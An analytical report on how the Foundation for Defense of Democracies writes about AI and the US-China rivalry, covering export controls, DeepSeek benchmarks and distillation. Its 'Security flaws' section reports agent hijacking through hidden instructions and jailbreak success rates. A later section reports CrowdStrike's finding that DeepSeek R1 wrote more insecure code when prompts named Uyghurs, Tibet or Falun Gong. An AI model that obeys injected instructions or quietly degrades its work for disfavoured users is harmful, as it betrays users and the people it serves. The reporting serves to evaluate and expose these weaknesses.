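# The Foundation for Defense of Democracies on AI and National Security

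## What FDD is and why it treats AI as a contest with China

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a research institute in Washington, D.C., that works on national security and foreign policy. FDD describes itself as nonpartisan and says it was founded shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its founders first called it Emet, Hebrew for "truth", and told the US tax authorities that it would work to improve Israel's image in North America; they widened the mission after the attacks. FDD became known for pressing for sanctions on Iran and opposing the 2015 nuclear agreement, and writers on US foreign policy often call it neoconservative. InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups, describes FDD's approach to China as confrontational.

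FDD had revenue of $23.9 million in 2023 and says it accepts no donations from foreign governments. Its older tax filings show that it relied heavily on a few American donors. Bernard Marcus, a founder of Home Depot, gave about half of the more than $20 million it raised from 2008 to 2011. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the United Arab Emirates had wired $2.5 million to the fundraiser Elliott Broidy, who sent it on to FDD for a conference about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. FDD replied that it had asked Broidy about links to foreign governments and that he had denied having any.

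Most of FDD's writing on AI comes from two teams. One is the Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation (CCTI), which studies how hostile states use cyber operations and proposes defences, according to its page on FDD's website. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, is its senior director, and Annie Fixler is its director, according to FDD's profile of Fixler. Leah Siskind, formerly deputy director of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, joined CCTI as a research fellow on hostile uses of AI, according to her biography in the programme for *Battleground AI* (2025), an FDD panel that included her and Montgomery. Both were also listed to appear at an FDD event in October 2026.

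The other team is the China Program. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, chairs it, and Craig Singleton, a former US diplomat, runs it day to day. Jack Burnham, a research analyst who works mainly on China's military, is FDD's most prolific author on AI. He wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 18 items that FDD listed under AI from September to December 2025. In late November 2026, FDD's *China Program* page still listed all three, along with Montgomery.

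FDD executives set up FDD Action in 2019 as a separate organisation and registered it to lobby. It holds briefing calls on matters before Congress and backs specific bills, so its output is advocacy, which an FDD policy brief need not be.

### Models, compute and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on training data. Training requires compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Answering users' requests afterwards, which engineers call inference, also requires compute.

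An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared a closed model to going to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe, as a guest on *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research institution. He added that many models sold as open are not fully open, since their developers may keep the training data to themselves. FDD usually calls all such models "open-source".

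Export controls are government limits on selling listed technology to foreign buyers. For AI, they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls.

### The argument of May 2025

FDD gave that office the fullest statement of its case in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a public comment filed on May 15, 2025, on a federal rule governing which foreign customers could buy American computing power. Its argument has three premises and a policy conclusion.

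First, FDD expects AI to decide whether the United States or China is stronger, militarily and economically. It points to the "intelligentized warfare" doctrine of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Under this doctrine, AI would help the PLA coordinate precision strikes on an enemy's command systems before the enemy could deploy. FDD also describes the PLA using AI in logistics, military hospitals and simulations that give officers without combat experience some practice at command. The Chinese government also wants AI to raise factory productivity and build up newer industries such as biotechnology and robotics.

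Doctrine and industrial plans are good evidence of what Chinese planners intend, but much weaker evidence of what AI will do for them. In its footnotes, FDD cites an article by Koichiro Takagi whose title raises the question of whether the PLA is overestimating AI, and one by Dennis Blasko on the doubts Chinese officers express among themselves. The body of the comment doesn't mention either concern.

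The second premise is that the Chinese Communist Party can use nominally private firms for the state's ends. FDD cites state-backed "national champions", the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges firms to cooperate with the authorities, and military-civil fusion, Beijing's programme for moving civilian technology into the armed forces. It concludes that the programme "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". The word "any" overstates the case. A duty to cooperate gives the state access to what a company has made, which is a serious matter for a foreign customer or a rival military, but it doesn't mean that the state chose what the company made or that the army can use all of it. Briefers on an FDD Action call a year later gave a more mixed picture of the same firms, saying that ByteDance ties AI to TikTok for the data, Alibaba rents out computing power,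 and others depend on state subsidies.

FDD also argues that China gains when foreign developers depend on its AI. It says Chinese firms give away capable models, and developers abroad build on them because they are cheap. The firms benefit from the improvements outsiders make and become, in FDD's phrase, "key nodes within the global AI stack", meaning the layers of chips, data centres, models and applications. FDD was writing four months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that FDD judged on par with leading Western ones. The spread of Chinese models since then has borne out the part of the claim about developers adopting them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who disagrees with much of Washington's talk of an AI race, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

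It is less clear whether wide use amounts to dependence. A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers can keep using it even if Beijing objects, while a company that relies on a closed American model could lose access if Washington objects. Edelman reported that this was the main worry he heard from Europeans at the Munich Security Conference. Chinese models may carry security flaws, and developers who get used to one family of models may stay with it for the next version. These are forms of influence, but they give China less control than a supplier has over a service it can switch off.

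FDD concludes from the three premises that Washington should deny China the key inputs and help friendly countries build on American technology. It has argued that BIS should tighten controls on advanced chips and on the weights of closed American models, and that security standards for approved foreign data centres should also cover the contractors, communications and equipment around them. The other five of its six recommendations would give priority access to chips to countries that screen foreign investment, match US export controls, protect university research, support US foreign policy, and keep their AI markets open to American firms. FDD was especially concerned about the Gulf, where Chinese money funds AI research at universities.

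The first three of those tests bear directly on whether a chip sold to a third country will end up serving China. Requiring support for US foreign policy and openness to American firms instead makes access to chips a reward. Here the two halves of the policy conflict, because a government that already fears a cut-off may see such conditions as a reason to prefer a free Chinese model, which is the result FDD wants to avoid. The FDD Action briefers answered that well-designed controls steer the spread of American AI towards allies without holding it back. That may be right, but they gave no example of a country that the terms had won over.

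### Who is ahead

FDD's writers share most of this argument but disagree about which country is winning. Articles from a few weeks of 2025 on FDD's *Artificial intelligence* page, which collects their signed work, reach different conclusions. On August 11, Pottinger and Liza Tobin published *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI*, about the end of a ban on chip exports. On September 1, Burnham and Fixler published *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*. On October 3, Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, also of the China Program, made a weaker claim in *China Could Win AI Fight*, which opens with a Chinese supercomputer modelled on the brain. Four days later, Burnham wrote that the United States "appears to be winning — for now".

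Burnham had China winning in September and America winning in October. Editors often write headlines, and some of the contradiction may be theirs, but the two pieces also covered different subjects. The September piece, written with Fixler, was about talent and steady research funding, which show their effects over many years. The October piece was about a test of DeepSeek's models against American ones by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. A country can have the better models this year while weakening the research base that produced them. Clifford May, FDD's president, left less room for such distinctions in an October 29 article on energy, writing, "We're in an arms race and there can be only one winner".

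Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a former State Department adviser on China, offered a more careful scheme on a briefing call with Singleton on April 16, 2026. He split the competition into four races, each with its own measure of who is ahead. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) records the call.

Fedasiuk put the United States clearly ahead in frontier capability, the race to build the best model, citing the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software vulnerabilities. He found it harder to say who led in adoption, the use of AI across a country's own companies and armed forces, because China's "AI Plus" programme had prompted a surge of support for domestic users. He thought China could catch up fast in global diffusion because its models' share of the world's token usage (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write) had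 risen from about 1 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2026. In the last race, resilience, or the capacity to adapt to shocks, he thought the United States had a lasting advantage.

The evidence for these verdicts is uneven. Many benchmarks show American leadership at the frontier, and Chan agrees that the United States leads there. The token figures would mean a thirtyfold rise in share in about a year, but FDD Action gives no source or counting method for them. Much use of open-weight models happens on private machines, where outsiders cannot count it. For resilience, the briefers drew on a comparison of the two countries' responses to COVID-19, which is weak evidence for a forecast about AI. The scheme still explains why the 2025 headlines disagreed, since an author who looks at models and one who looks at diffusion can both be right.

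### The Brookings objection

On the day of that call, Chan testified to the House select committee on competition with China. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, argued that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will raise output in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any cognitive task a person can. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

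On this account, China's developers compete instead on efficiency, adoption and physical products. They work on efficiency partly because they have to. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token, and the developers store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory (quantization). They pursue adoption by giving models away. They also put AI into physical products, where China's supply chains for batteries, sensors and motors help. The robot maker Unitree said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. On the Brookings podcast that June, Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" and said that the idea of a single race "flattens everything". Edelman said that in the United States the race serves more as an after-the-fact rationalisation of policy, although he thought a race was a genuine political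 and economic imperative in China.

Chan does not deny the rivalry. One of his articles is titled *China is running multiple AI races*, and in a Brookings explainer on the Chinese model Kimi K3 he called AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". He also supports keeping the most advanced chips from China, as one partial tool among several. The objection fits FDD's May 2025 comment less well than it fits the American laboratories, because FDD did not mention AGI there. FDD wrote about factories, robots, military logistics and cheap models for foreign developers, so its picture of China is much like Chan's.

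Fedasiuk's scheme answers much of what remains. He treats adoption and global diffusion as separate races and concedes that China may do well in both. His scheme has no separate place for efficiency or for robots and other physical uses, where Chan expects China to innovate faster. The larger difficulty is that the briefers separated the four races but then named compute as the thread connecting them all. Singleton told the call that "compute is power". By the briefers' count, Nvidia shipped about five million of its Blackwell chips in 2025 and Huawei about 800,000 of its Ascend 910C, a gap of roughly six to one even before accounting for the greater speed of Nvidia's chips.

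That gap matters a great deal for training a frontier model, but less for a firm that wants a cheap assistant. The same briefers estimated that a small or mid-sized model on local hardware is good enough for perhaps 70 to 80 percent of a desk worker's job, and said most buyers want a Toyota Corolla, not a Ferrari. If that is true, China can do well in adoption and diffusion with far fewer chips than America has, and a policy aimed mainly at chip supply will have most effect on the race to train frontier models, which America is already winning. The briefers partly recognized this, saying that the American response "cannot be limited to blocking chips". FDD has since paid more attention to adoption in America. Its October 2026 event with Montgomery and Siskind, announced in *FDD to Host Panel on Diffusing AI Across the U.S. Military* (2026), was titled "Winning the Adoption War".

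## What FDD says about DeepSeek and other Chinese models

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 compared well with leading Western models at a fraction of their cost. Ten days later, in FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), Jack Burnham wrote that the release appeared to be "a calculated move aimed at rattling confidence in America's AI leadership". His evidence was that it came in the first week of Donald Trump's second term. The timing also has an ordinary commercial explanation. In FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), Burnham described Chinese firms lining up launches for the Lunar New Year shopping season, and in 2025 the holiday fell nine days after R1 came out.

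Burnham had better grounds for doubting the cost. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train V3, a close relative of R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Burnham cited independent researchers who thought this too low because of the general training that comes before a model learns a particular task. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the figure does include that training. His conclusion still holds, because the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out the earlier research and experiments, which are part of the cost of developing a model.

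The same brief raised concerns about censorship and data collection. R1 refused questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and DeepSeek collected users' keystrokes and details of their operating systems. The data collection happens through DeepSeek's app and online service, so a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines mostly avoids it. Censorship can remain in the downloaded model, though its extent may depend on the language used. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in late 2025, the answers matched about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

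### How far behind the models are

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. A week later, in FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), Burnham reported that DeepSeek trailed in programming and cyber tasks but performed "nearly at parity" in science and mathematics. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, taken from a table CAISI published that December. They compare DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, with the American model that did best on each test.

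| Domain | Benchmark | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 66.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 66.7 | 54.8 | 11.9 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | 86.9 | 79.3 | 7.6 |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 82.2 | 5.5 |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 90.2 | 89.0 | 1.2 |
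| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 86.2 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 77.6 | 14.3 |

Burnham's summary is right about cyber and roughly right about science. It is less reliable on mathematics, where the gap on one of the two tests was wider than the gap in software engineering. The mathematics comparison also depends heavily on the American model chosen, since V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 but lost to OpenAI's GPT-5 on both tests. Burnham's claim that DeepSeek had improved dramatically is well supported. R1 had solved 25.4 percent of the software tasks, less than half the share V3.1 solved later the same year.

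He left out CAISI's finding that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance, which runs counter to the usual view that Chinese AI is cheaper. In November, Burnham and Leah Siskind still attributed the popularity of Chinese models partly to lower costs. CAISI (2026) got a different result that spring, when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

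CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro had matched American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. The two results differed largely because CAISI used harder or unpublished tests. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on a private software test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78, and 32 percent on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5.5 scored 71. The two models were within three points of each other on the three mathematics tests, but both scored 96 percent or more, so their near parity partly reflected tests that had become too easy.

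Later tests point to a somewhat shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), performed like an OpenAI model from the previous December overall and like an Anthropic model from February on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

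Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones in time can hide a large difference in what attackers could do with them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described a simulated attack on a corporate network that took 32 steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also never gained full control of the target software in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20 of them.

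In a joint report dated November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on competition with China cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The committees' chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. By their own dates, though, the lead was still five months. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI found a slightly longer lead in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Burnham's statement in October 2025 that America was winning "for now" has held up well.

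### Security flaws

Burnham also reported that testers could easily get DeepSeek's models to carry out malicious requests. CAISI had measured two different weaknesses, one of which was agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that attempts to steal login codes this way worked 37 percent of the time against DeepSeek and 4 percent against the American models.

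The other weakness is jailbreaking, in which a user with bad intentions words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

FDD's briefs do not distinguish between hijacking and jailbreaking. Hijacking is the more serious problem for a company choosing software, because the company is the victim. Jailbreak resistance matters less in an open-weight model from any country, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

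The 2025 results also don't hold for all Chinese models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood tailored attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. Its safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to write exploits when CAISI gave it that task as an agent.

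### Did DeepSeek write bad code on purpose?

FDD made its most serious charge in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*, published on November 26, 2025. Burnham and Siskind wrote that China's top models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line — they act on it". They based this on *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike had published six days earlier.

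CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a background instruction. A version might tell the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent each model every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had another AI model grade the code for security. The AI grader was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a human's grades on 85 samples.

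With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, relative to the baseline, but the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. R1 gave 250 answers to each version of the instruction, so the Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike chose that example from 121 versions, and most of the others presumably had smaller effects. Still, it found statistically significant effects for several of them, including those that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

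In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a web app for a Uyghur group. The app had password storage and an administrator's panel but no working login check, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

So the effect looks real, and a developer working for a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation has good reason to avoid R1. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to settle the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its conduct elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Party's line could have taught it to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with bad things, and that association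 could then have made its code worse. On that account, the insecure code is an accidental result of deliberate censorship. FDD hedged its headline with "May", but "Intentionally" is the explanation that CrowdStrike considered and thought unlikely.

Burnham and Siskind offered one piece of evidence for a built-in bias, writing that researchers had found vulnerabilities "added only after DeepSeek's reasoning process ended". CrowdStrike reported no such finding, and the closest passage in its report is about refusals. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Its reasoning before those refusals often included a detailed plan for the job, sometimes with snippets of code, but when the reasoning ended, R1 replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concluded that it must be in the model's weights, because the researchers had run the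 model without any outside filter.

The brief combines two results that CrowdStrike reported separately. The refusals are good evidence that training left R1 with a block on certain subjects. A reader of FDD's version would conclude that R1 plans secure code and then sabotages it, which the refusals don't show.

### Distillation and the charge of theft

In 2026, FDD shifted its attention from what Chinese models do to how their developers made them. In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher. The prompts cover a skill the developer wants its own model, the student, to have, such as fixing faulty code. The developer saves the teacher's answers, with the reasoning behind them if possible, discards the poor ones, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. This training adjusts the student's weights until it handles similar problems in a similar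 way. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student can learn from those grades. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights for any of this.

A few thousand answers from one model can be enough to help train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They published the method in a paper.

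In a memo to the House select committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this covertly. According to Burnham's February brief, which summarised the memo, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek staff had used third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, and had kept doing so over the past year.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other data. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

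MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the main subject of FDD's briefs, accounted for only about 150,000, or roughly 1 percent. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek chose them well. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is very useful for training a reasoning model. In others, it asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to help train DeepSeek's censorship.

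OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the American companies' logs. The US government has since backed their accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that named those three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

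In FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), Burnham calls this theft and treats it as settled that China is stealing American AI. The fake accounts and hidden identities support the word, since honest research needs neither. But distillation itself is common and, as AsiaOne reported, not illegal. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and complains that firms broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete. The evidence shows that firms used deception to break a contract. FDD's briefs assume that they also stole property, which is a separate legal question.

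Defenders of the Chinese firms can also fairly point out that copying goes both ways. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. That doesn't excuse the fake accounts, because the Chinese developers invited others to use their models by publishing the weights.

It is harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In their advisory, the agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these are judgements rather than measurements. The amounts of data involved suggest a middle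 position. Developers train the base of a frontier model on trillions of tokens, so the billions of tokens gained through distillation cannot replace that stage, but they can help a great deal in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and use tools.

Burnham's October 2025 brief treated DeepSeek's progress as proof that chip controls were too weak. If much of that progress came from querying American models, tighter chip controls would address only part of it. Anthropic argues, however, that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips.

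### What FDD wants done

Burnham and Siskind want Congress to ban Chinese models, including open-weight ones, from government devices and critical infrastructure, and to extend the ban to government contractors and service providers. The case is strong for the government's own devices, because the government controls them and can use other models. The ban would be harder to enforce on contractors. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee found that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is difficult to track. A developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, so a contractor may be running one without knowing. The committees put one group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" for this reason.

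Others object to restrictions in principle. As Washington weighed them in the summer of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so Huang is not a neutral judge. But the GLM-5.2 results suggest that a rule based on testing would identify dangerous models more precisely than one based on nationality. A ban on use also would not protect against attackers who use these models. The House committees cited public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

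Burnham and Siskind would pair the ban with support for American open-weight models. They want the Energy Department, which is opening datasets from its National Laboratories to private developers, to give priority to firms that work with open-source code. The House committees found no American open-weight model that competed on both price and performance.

The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and the same would apply to an American model of similar design. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a debate over whether open-weight models with advanced hacking skills are too dangerous to release. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it ran safety tests with security partners. OpenAI's president,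 Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, though OpenAI also has a commercial interest in selling closed models.

An American open-weight model good enough to win back customers would also be good enough for Chinese laboratories to study, adapt and distil without needing fake accounts. DeepSeek has already built one of its smaller models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. FDD's briefs don't discuss this trade-off. It may be worth accepting for models somewhat behind the frontier, which would still suit most businesses.

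The last proposal concerns the American laboratories. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Burnham welcomed this but argued that antitrust law would limit the sharing. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. Logs showing who buys access to a model, and how much they buy, could well fall under that exception.

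Burnham therefore wants the two agencies to issue new advice and Congress to amend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover AI firms explicitly. He also wants the government to speed up the creation of the AI-ISAC, a centre through which AI firms would share information about threats with one another and with federal agencies. The Trump administration proposed the centre in July 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for setting it up.

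The obvious objection is that the exception protects competition. Three of the largest sellers of AI would be exchanging data about their customers, which could help them set prices together or shut out a smaller rival. A shared blacklist would also sometimes catch honest users because, according to Anthropic, a single distillation prompt may look harmless and proxy services mix such prompts with ordinary customers' requests. An exemption that covered only technical indicators of an attack, and not prices or sales, would address most of these concerns. Anthropic was already sharing such indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers in February.

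In the February brief, Burnham also asked for more staff and steadier funding at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Faster testing would help with every decision about Chinese models, but understaffing is not the only cause of delay. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government.

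## Whether chip export controls work

Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can use to train and run models, whereas bans and tests deal with Chinese models after developers have built them. In FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (September 2025), Craig Singleton, Jack Burnham and Miles Kershner defended the controls against five common criticisms. They argued that well-targeted controls "need not be perfect to be powerful", and that controls succeed if they raise China's costs, slow it down and limit what it can build.

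### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip combines logic chips, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough that the logic chips don't sit idle. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the two side by side on a piece of silicon and connects them. A lithography machine uses light to print the logic chips' circuits onto blank silicon wafers.

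The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands has restricted their export since 2019, under American pressure, so Chinese chipmakers rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. To print details too fine for a single exposure, they use multi-patterning, which adds the pattern to the wafer in parts over several passes. This is slow, and each pass can introduce errors. Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk told the April 2026 FDD Action briefing that Chinese firms could reach roughly a 7-nanometre process this way, compared with 4 nanometres for the most advanced chips. Huawei's yield, the share of chips that work, could fall as low as 20 percent relative to that of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

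The briefers saw little that Congress could do about memory or packaging, where Chinese firms are making progress on their own. They saw more opportunity in lithography. A DUV machine costs about $100 million and needs constant servicing by ASML's engineers, and Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of them in 2023 and 2024. A ban on new sales would leave those machines running, but the briefers said a ban on servicing could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years.

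The logic is sound, but the timetable rests on a guess about how fast Chinese engineers could learn to maintain the machines themselves. The briefers say those engineers have already upgraded them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), published two months later by the American Enterprise Institute, where Fedasiuk works, makes the case more fully. It estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines, which together could almost certainly print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026.

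The briefers gave no source for their count of about 800,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and five million Nvidia Blackwells shipped in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Part of the difference may be that Huawei can ship chips containing processors it didn't make. Until 2024, it worked with a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million processors from TSMC. Each 910C contains two, so that stock would be enough for about a million 910Cs. If many of the 800,000 contain TSMC processors, the briefers' ratio of roughly six to one understates America's lead in production, and Huawei owed much of its output to a failure to enforce the controls.

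### Self-reliance, global reach and leverage

Critics often say that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Singleton, Burnham and Kershner reply that Beijing had been funding the industry since 2014 and had made self-sufficiency official policy by 2015, years before the controls took shape. The dates are right, but they show only that the controls didn't start the drive. The controls may still have strengthened it by cutting off Nvidia, which gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have won. ASML, which has its own sales to protect, argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

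Even so, a comparison with a world without controls supports FDD's view. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch had not blocked the sale. According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, SMIC would then probably have become a larger producer of advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. Any extra push towards self-reliance that the controls gave China would have to be very strong to offset that lost production.

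Critics also say that controls stop American AI from spreading. FDD points to the global reach of American cloud companies and to Nvidia's market value, then about $4 trillion. Nvidia's value shows that it sells a lot of chips, but it is weak evidence of whose models foreigners use. The absence of Huawei's AI chips abroad supports FDD's case better. By July 2025, the only known plan to install its Ascend chips in an overseas data centre was for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government had retracted the announcement.

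The best rejoinder concerns how widely Chinese models are used. The FDD Action briefers put these models' share of global token usage at about 1 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in 2026, without citing a source. Their figures resemble data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026.

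If the briefers' figures come from OpenRouter, "global" is the wrong word. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its customers are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. The rise in that market is still striking, but chip controls may not have caused it, because capable models that anyone can download for free would attract developers under any chip policy.

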